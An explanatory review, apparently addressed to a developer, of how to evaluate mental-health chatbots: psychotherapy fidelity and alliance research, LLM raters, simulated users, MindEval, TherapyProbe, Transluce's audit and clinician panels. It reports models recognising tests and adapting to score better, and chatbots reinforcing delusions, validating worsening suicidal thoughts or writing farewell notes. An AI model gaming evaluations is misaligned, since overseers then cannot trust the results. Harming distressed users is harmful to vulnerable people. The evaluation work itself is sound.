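Adherence hardly predicts outcomes. Webb and colleagues thought that fidelity might play little role in symptom change, though they advised caution because results varied widely between studies. With young people the link is statistically significant, but Collyer and colleagues estimated that it would fall to 0.07 if journals had moderately favoured positive findings, and would turn negative if they had strongly favoured them. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, a meta-analysis comparing humanistic therapy with other therapies, found no sign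 that adherence affected how the therapies compared.

Competence predicts outcomes better, at least with adults. Its correlation with outcome rose from 0.07 to 0.17 between the two reviews, possibly because measurement improved. Power and colleagues point out that researchers in the 1980s and 1990s often counted particular techniques or used generic checklists, while more recent researchers have used more reliable scales and sometimes a second rater. The choice of studies doesn't seem to explain the rise, because the figure stayed at 0.17 when Power and colleagues added studies that only the earlier review had included.

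The 0.17 is also less reliable because it comes from studies that treated every client as independent. Each therapist sees several clients, and some therapists get better results than others for reasons that have little to do with technique. If those therapists also tend to earn high competence ratings, competence will correlate with outcome even if the techniques do nothing. Power and colleagues separately pooled seven samples whose analyses allowed for this, and the correlation for competence fell to 0.03. But those samples had only 517 patients in total, and the interval, −0.15 to 0.21, includes both zero and 0.17. The combined measure of adherence and competence had a higher correlation, 0.23, though it came from three samples and its interval starts at 0.01.

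The distinction matters to the developer because she could use ratings for two jobs, and a rating that works for one could fail at the other. Choosing between version A and version B is like choosing between two therapists, so she would need to know whether better-rated therapists get better results overall. Finding the conversations in which version A served someone badly is like identifying which of one therapist's clients did badly, so she would need ratings that predict outcomes within a single therapist's caseload.

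The figures for CBT are the most encouraging in the table. A correlation of 0.38 with depression outcomes would make the CTRS a useful but rough guide. That figure comes from very few studies, but Power and colleagues also found the strongest competence effects in cognitive therapy and in treatment for anxiety and depression. In treatment for addiction, the correlation was negative. They suspect that skill matters more in CBT because therapists must deliver many complex techniques. If so, competence ratings would be more useful for a chatbot that delivers structured CBT than for one that mostly listens.

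### Alliance and the problem of early improvement

Alliance has a stronger and much better established link with outcome. Only 2% of the samples that Flückiger and colleagues pooled had a negative correlation. The correlation was almost the same for internet therapy (0.275 across 23 samples) as for face-to-face therapy. It was weaker in some groups, such as people in treatment for substance use (0.14) or eating disorders (0.15). It was also a little weaker in studies from 2011 onwards (0.22) than in older ones (0.26).

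The alliance correlates with outcome almost as strongly when outside observers rate it (0.22) as when clients do (0.25). This is encouraging for anyone who has only transcripts, because clinicians and language models reading them are also observers. But Flückiger and colleagues describe the alliance as a quality that emerges between two people over time, and they argue that raters can't code any single response as representing it. A judge that scores one reply at a time would therefore be measuring something else. Alliance scores are also hard to compare across studies, because researchers used 39 different measures in these samples, and even the best-known ones share less than half of their variance.

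An alliance rating may also be high because the treatment has already worked. A client who has started sleeping again will probably think well of the therapist, agree that they have been working on the right things, and have a good final score. Consistent with this, alliance correlated with outcome at 0.22 when clients or observers rated it in the first five sessions and at 0.30 when they rated it near the end, or about 5% and 9% of the variance. Even the early correlation may partly reflect clients who improved quickly.

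Studies that track the same client from session to session offer a better test. Flückiger and colleagues cite several in which a change in a client's alliance was associated with a later change in their symptoms. Because each client is compared with themselves, these results can't come from some people being generally easier to like and treat. They suggest that a good alliance does help, although nobody can tell from the pooled 0.278 how much reflects that help and how much reflects early improvement. A developer who asks for an alliance rating only in the last conversation will get the rating most affected by earlier improvement.

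Competence and alliance also overlap. Webb and colleagues found a smaller link between competence and outcome in studies that controlled for alliance, so competence ratings may partly reflect a good working relationship. Only 12% of the samples in the later review controlled for alliance. Power and colleagues also describe established evidence linking outcomes to therapists' interpersonal skills more broadly, including empathy.

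### Why fidelity predicts so little

It would be odd if skill made no difference to a treatment that works, so researchers have looked for reasons why the correlations might understate it. One candidate is noise in the ratings. Muse (2013), in *A systematic review*, notes that researchers have suggested the poor reliability of CBT competence ratings as a possible reason for inconsistent results. The formula for reliability in the first section can be turned around to estimate what a study would have found with perfect measures:

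true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the outcome measure)

Take the 0.07 that Webb and colleagues found for competence, and suppose that the ratings had a reliability of 0.59 and the outcome questionnaires 0.85:

0.07 ÷ √(0.59 × 0.85) = 0.07 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.10

Perfect measurement would have raised the variance explained from 0.5% to 1%. Correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation from 0.07 to the 0.28 found for alliance only if the ratings had a reliability of about 0.07, meaning that 93% of their variation was noise. Competence ratings are more reliable than that. Among the studies of young people that used observers and reported reliability, most met a reasonable standard.

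Agreement between two raters of the same session doesn't capture all of the noise, however. A therapist's performance may vary from week to week, and the studies in the 2022 review rated only 32% of sessions on average. If the rated sessions don't represent the whole treatment well, the effective reliability might be 0.3 instead of 0.59. The corrected correlation would then be 0.14, which would still explain only 2% of the variance.

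A narrow range of therapist skill could also hide much of any link between quality ratings and outcomes. Researchers running clinical trials usually train and supervise the therapists and check their recordings, so very poor therapists don't appear in the data. *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes* followed young people after CBT for anxiety. Every therapist's average rating was above the minimum for adequate competence, so the study's correlations can't show how incompetent therapy affects clients.

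Researchers have a standard correction for this too, but it requires knowing how much the range has narrowed. If competence varies twice as much in ordinary practice as in the trials, applying both corrections raises 0.07 to about 0.19, or just under 4% of the variance in outcomes. The more recent estimate of 0.17 rises to about 0.44, or almost 20%. The factor of two is a guess, so neither figure is an estimate of the true link. But competence could still matter quite a lot if the later review is nearer the truth and ordinary therapists differ much more than those in trials.

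Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, studied ordinary practice in two public clinics in Stockholm. They scored 29 therapists on a revised version of the CTRS, and about a quarter fell below the threshold for competence. Patients improved substantially, but neither adherence nor competence had any detectable link with how much they improved. The study was too small to rule out a link. Each therapist had one competence score, and only 23 therapists went on to treat the 85 patients. With 23 data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a link of the size found in CBT research.

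The relationship may also be nonlinear. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and colleagues that found no linear effect of competence, although the most competent 10% of therapists had better outcomes and the least competent 10% had the worst. For adherence, Collyer and colleagues cite a review in which outcomes improved little once therapists delivered more than around 60–80% of what the programme prescribed. They also mention that moderate adherence may work best, because a therapist who sticks rigidly to the manual can't respond to the person.

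A chatbot can fail in ways that a trained therapist almost never would, such as agreeing with a delusion, so the developer's transcripts may well vary more in quality than the treatment in any trial. If ratings mainly separate terrible treatment from adequate treatment, she could use them to catch bad conversations but should put little weight on whether version A averages 44 or 46. This is an optimistic interpretation that studies of trained therapists can't confirm.

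### When the client shapes the rating

Therapists also adapt to each client, which can hide a real benefit. Suppose skilled use of a technique always adds two points of improvement on a depression questionnaire. Clients with milder problems improve by six points without it and eight with it, while clients with severe problems improve by two without it and four with it. Therapists put most of their effort into severe cases, so those clients make up three-quarters of the high-skill sessions and one-quarter of the low-skill ones. The average improvement is then five points in both groups, even though the technique helped every client who received it.

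| | Milder problems | Severe problems | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill sessions | 75% of clients, 6 points | 25% of clients, 2 points | 5 points |
| High-skill sessions | 25% of clients, 8 points | 75% of clients, 4 points | 5 points |

The averages are identical, and the correlation between skill and improvement is zero, although skill helped every client who got it.

Clients can also affect the ratings. An organised, motivated client makes it easy for a therapist to get through the agenda and review the homework, so the session scores well, but that client was already likely to improve. Collyer and colleagues cite a study in which adherence to the manual predicted worse outcomes for clients with low motivation and had no link with outcomes for motivated ones. Therapists may have followed the manual most closely with the clients it wasn't helping, or pressing on with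 it may have put those clients off.

Bergvall and colleagues scored competence in role-plays with a standardised patient so that every therapist would face the same difficulty. Their null result therefore can't come from therapists doing their best work with harder clients. But they couldn't tell from these scores whether a therapist did better with one real patient than with another.

Random assignment would avoid this problem when the developer compares version A with version B, but not when she compares conversations within one version, where a low score may only mean that the user was having a terrible night.

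### Language models as raters of human sessions

Rating by hand is slow, and the samples in the 2022 review averaged 90 patients and 16 therapists. Language models can score thousands of sessions, but researchers can test whether those scores predict outcomes only if they also have outcome data.

*Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings of sessions with clients' reports of how they were doing. Nine professional counsellors held 859 fifty-minute text sessions with 82 recruited adults who had no severe symptoms. Three experts rated 79 of the sessions on the observer version of the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI). GPT-4, given detailed guidelines and told to cite evidence, rated the same sessions, and its ratings correlated with the experts' at about 0.50. GPT-4 then rated the remaining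 sessions, and its scores correlated with clients' answers on the Outcome Rating Scale (ORS) at about 0.30.

That is as high as the pooled figure for human raters, which is a little suspicious for a judge that agreed only moderately with experts. A client who has had a good week will probably score well on the ORS and also write cheerful, cooperative messages, which a language model could mistake for a good alliance. The study compared the alliance with the client's state around the same time, so it doesn't show that a strong alliance in one session led to improvement by the next. The 859 sessions also came from only 82 people, about ten each, so they are weaker evidence than 859 independent sessions would be.

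A larger study, *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, November 2026), analysed 1,573 therapy sessions with 37 clients but included no symptom measure. Language models scored how empathic each therapist turn was and how far it explored the client's experience. They also scored how much the client disclosed in the next turn and which emotions the client expressed. The models' scores agreed well with those of trained student annotators (ICCs from 0.60 to 0.81), though none of the annotators was a clinician.

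Clients disclosed slightly more after an empathic turn. The standardised coefficient was 0.086, so a rise of one standard deviation in empathy went with a rise of 0.086 standard deviations in disclosure. The sample of 119,233 client turns was large enough to distinguish such a small association from zero easily. The coefficient for exploratory questions was the same. Rapport in the previous session, which the model rated with the bond items of the WAI, was not associated with disclosure.

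Disclosure is part of the process of therapy rather than an outcome. People often need to say difficult things before anyone can help with them, but a person can disclose a great deal every week and stay depressed. The same model scored both empathy and disclosure, so some of the association could come from bias in the model's scoring, such as a tendency to rate any emotional exchange highly on both.

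After empathic turns, clients expressed more sadness, anxiety, fear and depression (0.118) and slightly less enjoyment (−0.037). Chen and colleagues suggest that empathy may make people feel safe enough to acknowledge distress. If they are right, developers who treat a sadder next message as a sign of failure will mark down some of their chatbot's better replies.

### What clients' reactions and ratings add

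Clients' responses during a session also reflect what they think of it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling*, collected 2,382 text sessions from a free Chinese counselling service. Annotators labelled each client response in a subset as positive (such as confirming what the counsellor said or taking an idea further) or negative (such as defending a belief, expressing confusion or answering sarcastically). Across 419 sessions, clients with a larger share of negative reactions tended to give the session a lower score (correlation −0.21).

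The session score came from four questions about whether the client had gained new perspectives, knew what to change, and felt confident about coping and about the counselling itself. None of these questions measures symptoms. Only about a fifth of sessions had a score, and the clients who skipped the survey may have been the least satisfied. Sessions with at least one negative reaction scored only slightly lower, averaging 15.79 against 16.14 for all scored sessions.

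A score that simply subtracted points for negative reactions would discourage counsellors from challenging their clients, even though challenges can be useful. When counsellors challenged clients by offering an interpretation or inviting them to try something new, clients responded negatively 4.8% of the time, compared with 2.9% after supportive replies. Challenges also led more often to "extending", in which the client reflects further or describes a change, and extending was the positive behaviour most closely linked with high session scores. A chatbot that never challenged its users would get fewer negative reactions, but its users would probably have fewer insights. Timing seems to matter, because clients were more likely to extend after a challenge if they had responded well to earlier ones.

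Negative reactions were also rare, at 753 of more than 26,000 labelled responses, and hard for software to detect. The researchers' classifier scored only 35% on F1, which combines the share of negative reactions it found with the share of its flags that were correct. Current models may do much better, but people resist indirectly. For example, a user who has given up on a chatbot may just type "ok".

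Asking clients for a rating avoids having to interpret such messages. *Beyond Reflection* (Inaba, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison of ratings with distress, using 6,589 hour-long Japanese text counselling sessions. Clients rated each session on 20 items for a total of up to 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled their distress from 0 to 3 throughout the session, and Inaba subtracted the first-half average from the second-half average. Higher ratings were associated with larger falls in distress (rank correlation 0.27). Distress fell by an average of 0.20 points in the top-rated third of sessions and rose by 0.14 in the bottom third.

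The sessions behind this result were role-plays between professional counsellors and trainees. The "clients" had no distress of their own to reduce, so their falling distress scores reflect how they chose to play the part. Someone who thinks their counsellor is doing well may act out feeling better and give a high rating for the same reason. Both measures also come from a single hour. The result shows that high ratings tend to accompany falling expressed distress within a conversation, but not whether either would predict recovery, such as a lower PHQ-9 score a month later.

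Inaba also looked at which counsellor behaviours were associated with better sessions. Affirmation, meaning specific praise for a client's strengths or efforts, made up 9.9% of counsellors' messages in the top third and 6.5% in the bottom third. It correlated at 0.20 with falling distress, while reflection, the skill the MITI rewards most visibly, had almost no correlation. Counsellors were slightly more likely to affirm a client just after a more distressed message, so the link doesn't seem to come from praising people who were already feeling better.

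The pattern barely carried over to other data. Inaba trained a simple model on how often the Japanese counsellors used each behaviour and applied it to English conversations with untrained supporters. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.07 with emotional improvement. Inaba also warns that language models could turn affirmation into indiscriminate praise. A chatbot can easily put a compliment in every message, far outside the 6.5% to 9.9% range over which these sessions differed.

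## Collecting or simulating the conversations to be scored

The developer has 10,000 real chatbot conversations to score, but most researchers have none. They instead take questions from public forums, write scripts, or use a simulated user, a language model that plays a person seeking help. The developer may need these methods too, because she can't tell from her logs how version B would have handled someone who got version A.

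| Material | What it can show | Cost | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real logs | How the chatbot treats its actual users, and how often it fails them | Little for the developer, apart from protecting privacy; outsiders can rarely get them at all | People who avoid the chatbot or gave up on it; people in rare kinds of crisis, unless the sample is huge |
| Public forum questions | How the chatbot answers a real person's opening message | Almost nothing | Anyone who would never post their problem in public |
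| Scripted vignettes | Whether the chatbot recognises a known danger in fixed wording | Some hours of a clinician's time | People who hint, ramble or change their minds |
| Simulated users | How a long conversation develops, and how two versions treat the same "person" | Computing time, plus the work of designing and checking the users | Anyone the designers didn't think of, or whom the model can't play convincingly |

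### Real logs, forum questions and scripts

Real logs are the best evidence of how a chatbot behaves in use. OpenAI notes that developers can sample them to see how often each kind of failure occurs, and that the models' behavior in them is less likely to be affected by testing. Outside evaluators generally can't see these logs. Anthropic has piloted a compromise in which outside researchers configure an analysis, try it on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and then have the company run it on conversations with Claude.

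Distress is also rare in general logs. epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, in which 0.21% involved an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem. That is about 1,300 conversations, or about 21 in a random sample of 10,000. The definition was conservative, and the share depends heavily on which conversations researchers count.

A developer can't simply replay the user's messages from an old log to a new version of a model. If the new version had answered the third message differently, the user would have written a different fourth one. DelusionEval (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) partly solves this problem by giving a model the earlier part of a real transcript from someone who reported psychological harm and testing how it responds. However, the test can't show how the user would have replied to the new response.

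Forum questions have the same limitation, starting with the first message. *PsychEval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes datasets such as PsyQA, a large Chinese collection of questions and answers, as mostly fragmented exchanges that don't develop as a course of therapy does. People posting on a forum also tend to set out the whole problem at once, because they expect a single answer from each stranger, whereas a chatbot user may open with "can't sleep".

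Scripts let clinicians cover dangers too rare to find in a log, and they give every model exactly the same words. Sentio's *Original Research* put crisis-level scenarios to six major models and found that none met basic clinical safety standards. However, a script can't react to the chatbot, so if the chatbot asks a good question that the scriptwriter didn't anticipate, it gets no answer.

### How to build a simulated user

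Medical schools hire actors to play patients. In *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) explain why this is hard to do with chatbots on a large scale. Actors are expensive to train, can find it distressing to imitate symptoms for long periods, and would have to read any harmful replies the chatbot produced. Their performances also vary, which makes chatbots difficult to compare.

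To simulate the woman who is dreading her talk on Thursday, the developer would write instructions for a language model in four parts. The profile gives the woman's age, job, history and symptoms. The hidden fact is that she has started drinking before presentations, which she will admit only if the chatbot asks how she copes. Her disclosure style is to write short messages and deflect the first personal question with a joke. The stopping rule is that she leaves after two replies that ignore what she said, or after 20 messages. The developer can then run the simulation several times with each version of the chatbot, because the model won't play her identically every time, and check which version gets her to admit the drinking.

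Published simulators handle these parts differently. Wang and colleagues had a language model extract each profile from a transcript of a real counselling session, using a list of 61 possible symptoms and traits such as resistance to the therapist. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of fixed personas. *CACTUS* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives each of 150 clients three attitudes. A positive client cooperates, a negative one may turn sarcastic or change the subject, and a neutral one does some of both. In *TherapyProbe*, each user has a level of distress, trust and readiness to disclose, and the model playing the user adjusts all three after every reply.

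The rules for ending a simulated conversation are crude. Lee and colleagues end a session when the client model produces an end marker, and Wang and colleagues end it when the client starts repeating a phrase such as "thank you". Other simulations run for a fixed number of turns, which removes one of the clearest signs of a bad conversation, the user leaving.

### How researchers check that a simulated user is realistic

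To check whether simulated users keep to their profiles, Wang and colleagues extracted a second profile from each simulated session and compared it with the original. The best models reproduced symptoms well, with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The models reproduced traits less accurately, with the best scoring 0.78 and two of the four scoring about 0.6. Resistance to the therapist was among the least consistent traits, which is a serious weakness because a counsellor's skill shows most clearly with a client who doesn't want to cooperate.

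Another check compares the simulated user's messages with a human's. In *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), ten psychologists played patients from written profiles in 25-minute conversations with a chatbot. GPT-5 then wrote its own versions of 432 of their messages, playing the same patient at the same point in the conversation. The researchers represented the content and style of every message numerically and plotted the results in two dimensions. On this plot, GPT-5's messages were closer to the human ones when it had the full instructions than when either the patient profile or the style rules were left out. Without the style rules, it wrote almost ten times as much as the humans.

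This is decent evidence that the instructions help, but the humans in the comparison were psychologists pretending to be patients. The mapping method (t-SNE) also distorts distances, so the map is better evidence of how the instructions rank than of how close the best one came to the human messages. In one region of the map, patients didn't immediately agree or engage, and most of the messages there came from humans.

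Simulated users in other studies are also too agreeable. Lee and colleagues found that theirs tended to accept whatever the counsellor proposed and revealed their profiles too directly. One called its own thinking error by its technical name, "labeling". If a simulated user volunteers everything, hiding facts in its profile is useless, because even a chatbot that never asks a good question will learn them.

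Real logs would provide a better check, but the Center for Humane Technology points out that most people who build simulators do so because they have no real logs. It also warns that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and can adapt their behaviour to do better. An unrealistic simulated user can therefore distort the results both by behaving unlike a real person and by alerting the chatbot to the test.

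### MindEval

MindEval is one of the most fully documented evaluations of this kind. Sword Health built it with clinical psychologists while developing its own mental health model. One language model plays the patient, another is the chatbot being tested, and a third judges the whole conversation. About half of the 50 simulated patients have severe symptoms of depression or anxiety. Each has a four-paragraph life story, because without one the model playing the patient kept reusing a few generic backgrounds. The chatbot is told to act as a clinician and gets some information about the patient in advance, so its scores may not apply to an ordinary assistant with no prior information about the user.

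A standard conversation has 20 turns after the patient's opening "Hello", about ten from each side. Conversations of this length took roughly 20 minutes when humans played the patient. The judge scores each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria, and the test covered twelve models.

| Criterion | What it covers | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | Correct knowledge, and interventions that suit the patient | 2.18 | 3.79 |
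| Ethical and professional conduct | Boundaries, respect and inclusiveness | 2.31 | 4.58 |
| Assessment and response | Understanding the patient and adapting to them | 2.28 | 3.67 |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | Building a collaborative relationship | 2.28 | 4.03 |
| AI-specific communication quality | Natural, concise writing without invented facts | 1.75 | 3.11 |
| Average of all five | | 2.16 | 3.83 |

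Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, followed by GLM-4.6 (3.76), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.68) and GPT-5 (3.60). All twelve models date from 2025 and their developers have since released newer ones, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 (3.43) beat the 27-billion-parameter version (3.35), so size didn't guarantee a better score. The "thinking" version of a large Qwen model scored well below the ordinary version.

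The psychologists' comments help explain the low scores. Models wrote more than ten sentences per turn on average, and one offered four options to a patient with severe depression and little energy. The psychologists also commented that the chatbots supplied all the solutions without first asking patients for their own ideas. When Pombal and colleagues told the models to keep each turn below four sentences, the average score rose, but the best score fell.

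To test the judge, four psychologists rated 60 conversations, in which 20 simulated patients each talked to three models. Pairs of psychologists agreed on which of two models had done better with the same patient 53% to 76% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The judge agreed with individual psychologists 56% to 77% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. Rank correlations across all the conversations (Kendall's tau) were 0.16 to 0.42 between the judge and each psychologist, and 0.12 to 0.39 between psychologists. Pombal and colleagues call correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 "moderate-to-high" because they are typical in machine translation. They are low by the standards a clinic would want, and the judge can't be much more trustworthy than the psychologists it imitates.

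Scores fell considerably on every criterion when conversations lasted 40 turns instead of 20. They were also up to 5% lower with severely ill patients than in the standard set. Both results are plausible, but the chatbots may not be the only cause. The patient model may become repetitive over 40 turns and make the conversation worse, or the judge may score more harshly when the patient still sounds miserable at the end. No human therapists took the test, so it can't show whether their scores would also drop with severely ill patients.

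The choice of model to play the patient also affects the ranking. When GPT-5 played the patients instead of Claude Haiku 4.5, about 9 of the 66 pairs of models changed order. Models with similar scores are the most likely to swap places, and a developer's two candidate versions will often have similar scores. Developers should therefore run the comparison with at least two different models playing the patient.

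MindEval also leaves out imminent self-harm and other high-risk situations, where a mistake would be most dangerous. Pombal and colleagues had planned a sixth criterion for crises, but the models either responded safely or refused to engage, including when asked to play the patient.

### Harm that builds up over several turns

*TherapyProbe* tested three open-source mental health chatbots, first with a script and then in long conversations with simulated users. The chatbots did fairly well on the script, giving suitable resources 92%, 88% and 85% of the time when asked directly about suicide in 50 crisis prompts. At each turn of the simulated conversations, a search procedure chose one of six moves for the user, such as seeking validation or revealing a crisis, and favoured moves that had led to failures before. The search found 67 distinct ways for the conversations to go wrong. All three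 chatbots missed suicidal thoughts that users disclosed indirectly over several turns.

The most common failure was the "validation spiral", which occurred in 19 of the 67 paths. In one example, a user says at first that nothing seems to matter. By the fifth turn they think everyone would be better off without them, and by the twelfth they see no point in continuing. Each time, the chatbot replies that the feeling is painful, understandable or valid. A rater who sees one reply at a time might give each a good mark for empathy, but would miss that the chatbot never offers a way to cope or asks whether the user is in danger.

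Three mental health practitioners read 12 of the failed conversations without labels. All three found the validation spirals concerning, and they rated the severity 3.8 out of 5 on average. They read only conversations that the software had already flagged, so their ratings don't show how often it raises false alarms. The software was searching for failures, so the 67 it found don't give a failure rate. With random moves and the same amount of computing, it found 29.

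The example also can't show that validation made anybody more hopeless, because the search procedure could make the user escalate and was rewarded when the chatbot failed. The transcript does show that the chatbot did nothing useful when the user got worse.

A larger audit, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), found a similar pattern in nine models. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that concerning behaviour often accumulated over a conversation instead of appearing in a single reply. Intervening early reduced this behaviour for the next five turns.

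### Transluce's evaluation

Unlike most builders of simulated users, Transluce had information about real users. In the evaluation it published on 31 August 2026, 157 simulated users talked to 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The variants came from American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. There were more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each.

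To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). The companies did not share the conversations. Transluce has published a dataset describing this real usage, along with its personas, rubrics and transcripts, so other researchers can check and reuse them.

Transluce defined 14 behaviours with more than 30 clinical experts, and automated judges checked simulated conversations for them. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are less clear-cut, such as helping with creative writing about suicide when details suggest that the user is writing about themselves. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude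 Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these percentages don't estimate how often real conversations go wrong. They are better suited to comparing models, because every model was tested with the same simulated users.

Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occurred in the same reply. For example, a model might urge someone to seek support and then write the farewell note they asked for.

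Transluce also compared models reached through the API, a direct connection for programmers, with models in the companies' apps. Most evaluators use the API, but most of the public uses the apps, to which companies may have added their own instructions and safeguards. Companies can therefore object that API tests make their products look worse than they are. With special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. It couldn't make this comparison for older models such as GPT-4o, which were no longer available in the apps, so the high rates for those models apply only to the API.

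Calibrating simulated users against real usage makes them more likely to raise the subjects that real users raise, and in similar words. It doesn't show that they react to a good or bad reply as real people would. This uncertainty matters a great deal when researchers score what happens to the user, but less when they score only the chatbot's behaviour, as Transluce did.

### When a model fills in the questionnaire

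Some researchers also estimate whether the simulated user got better. In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-3.5 played the client, and GPT-4o estimated the client's mood on the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), on which people rate ten positive and ten negative emotions from 1 to 5. GPT-4o first estimated from the client's intake form how strongly the person "might have experienced" each emotion, though the instructions for this step already mentioned that the person had received counselling. It made a second estimate after reading the counselling session, and the study treated the difference between the two as the change in mood.

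Lee and colleagues' own counselling model raised positive emotions by 1.17 points among clients with a positive attitude and by 0.65 among those with a negative one. They treat this difference as evidence for the method, since cooperative clients might well benefit more. But they had told the first group to be hopeful and appreciative and the second to be pessimistic, so GPT-4o could have produced the same difference just by detecting which instructions the client was following.

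They also argue that the scores resemble those of real people. The simulated clients averaged 28.4 for positive emotions and 22.5 for negative ones, compared with 33.3 and 17.4 in a human study. Those gaps are about 0.7 and 0.8 of a standard deviation, so the match is not especially close. Even identical averages wouldn't show that the method distinguishes people who improved from those who didn't.

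Pan and colleagues did something similar over whole courses of therapy. GPT-5 turned 369 published case reports into sequences of six to ten sessions, writing both the counsellor's and the client's words. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, read the transcripts and scored the client on questionnaires that included the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II). Depression scores fell by an average of 0.45 from one session to the next, and Pan and colleagues conclude that their benchmark authentically models psychological change. (The fall isn't in ordinary BDI-II points. The real form runs from 0 to 63, while the average here was 1.87, so the researchers evidently used another scale.)

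The improvement here was largely scripted, because GPT-5 followed a treatment plan that moved from assessment through intervention to consolidating gains. A falling depression score shows that GPT-5 wrote a story of recovery and that DeepSeek rated it as one. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that the case reports under-represented clients who were highly resistant or acutely suicidal.

Wang and colleagues instead had the simulated client fill in questionnaires about the session and the therapeutic alliance. The resulting scores could distinguish good counselling sessions from poor ones. But a language model produced the answers, so the client's report of feeling understood is generated text, not a record of a person's experience.

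When a model playing a simulated user fills in a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, it predicts what someone with that profile might answer after such a conversation. These scores are not clinical outcomes, because there is no person whose symptoms could be measured over the two weeks that the PHQ-9 covers. The model bases its prediction on the profile, the transcript, and what it learned in training about how such cases usually go. If it learned that people feel better after CBT, it may predict improvement merely because the chatbot used CBT vocabulary.

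The prediction therefore can't validate a quality score. If a judge scores version A higher and a second model predicts greater improvement for its users, the two may agree only because they share assumptions about good therapy. Running another 10,000 simulations would only estimate the model's prediction more precisely.

The same caution applies when the predicted change is for the worse. *TherapyProbe* cites an earlier system, EmoAgent, in which 34% of simulations ended with worse PHQ-9 scores. Those conversations are worth reading, but the figure doesn't mean that a third of vulnerable users would deteriorate.

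A predicted questionnaire score could still be a useful proxy. To find out, the developer would have to apply the same method to conversations with real users, ask those users to complete the questionnaire some weeks later, and compare their answers with the predictions.

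## Scoring by clinicians

The developer needs someone to score her conversations, whether they come from logs or from simulated users. Researchers usually treat clinicians' scores as the standard other methods must match, and many papers report a panel's average as if it were the correct answer. How far the average can be trusted depends on who the clinicians were, what they judged and how much they agreed.

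### How to run a panel

In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had mental health professionals rate short written answers to questions from a public forum. The median rater took 82 minutes to rate 20 answers, or about four minutes each. If three clinicians each rated all 10,000 of the developer's transcripts at that pace, they would need about 2,000 hours in total, and a whole conversation takes longer to read than a forum answer. The developer will therefore have to draw a random sample, perhaps 150 conversations from each version.

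The choice of raters affects the result. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose three psychiatrists with different specialties, theoretical orientations and patients. Three clinicians who had trained together would probably have agreed more, but higher agreement would not have made their scores correct.

The rubric needs a pilot. Li and colleagues tried theirs on eight people over three rounds, and added an "I am not sure" option to two questions that some experts were unsure how to answer. The raters then train by scoring the same practice conversations, comparing their scores and discussing why one gave a 2 and another a 4. The three psychiatrists did this for 90 minutes. In a stricter procedure, raters repeat the exercise with new examples until their agreement reaches a level set in advance. The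 final sample must exclude the practice conversations because the raters have already heard each other's views on them.

The developer should then hide which version produced each conversation and shuffle the order. Li and colleagues didn't even tell their raters that language models had written some of the answers. She can't blind her raters completely, because an attentive reader will start to recognise version A by its frequent exercises after a dozen transcripts.

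Each clinician rates alone, and all of them rate at least some of the same conversations so that the developer can compute agreement. She should compute it before the raters discuss any cases, because discussion tends to bring them into agreement, and a kappa computed afterward would partly measure how persuasive some of them were. After that, she needs to decide whether to keep the separate scores or adjudicate, which means settling each disagreement by discussion or by a senior clinician's ruling.

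### General scales and criteria for each conversation

The raters could answer the same general question about every conversation, such as how empathic the chatbot was on a scale of 1 to 5, or a clinician could write separate criteria for each conversation. For the woman who dreads her talk on Thursday, the criteria might be that the chatbot asks what happened last year, doesn't promise that the talk will go well, and finds out how she copes.

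A general scale takes little work to set up and gives comparable scores across conversations, but each rater has to decide what a score of 4 means. Specific criteria settle much of that in advance, but they reflect the judgment of whoever wrote them, and a chatbot may get no credit for a good reply that the writer didn't foresee.

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark that more than 80 licensed experts helped to develop. OpenAI criticised most earlier evaluations for focusing on emergencies and using "broad, predefined criteria". According to a machine-written news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), the benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, and the experts came from 22 countries. The conversations range from everyday concerns to emergencies, and the simulated users include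 teenagers, adults and carers.

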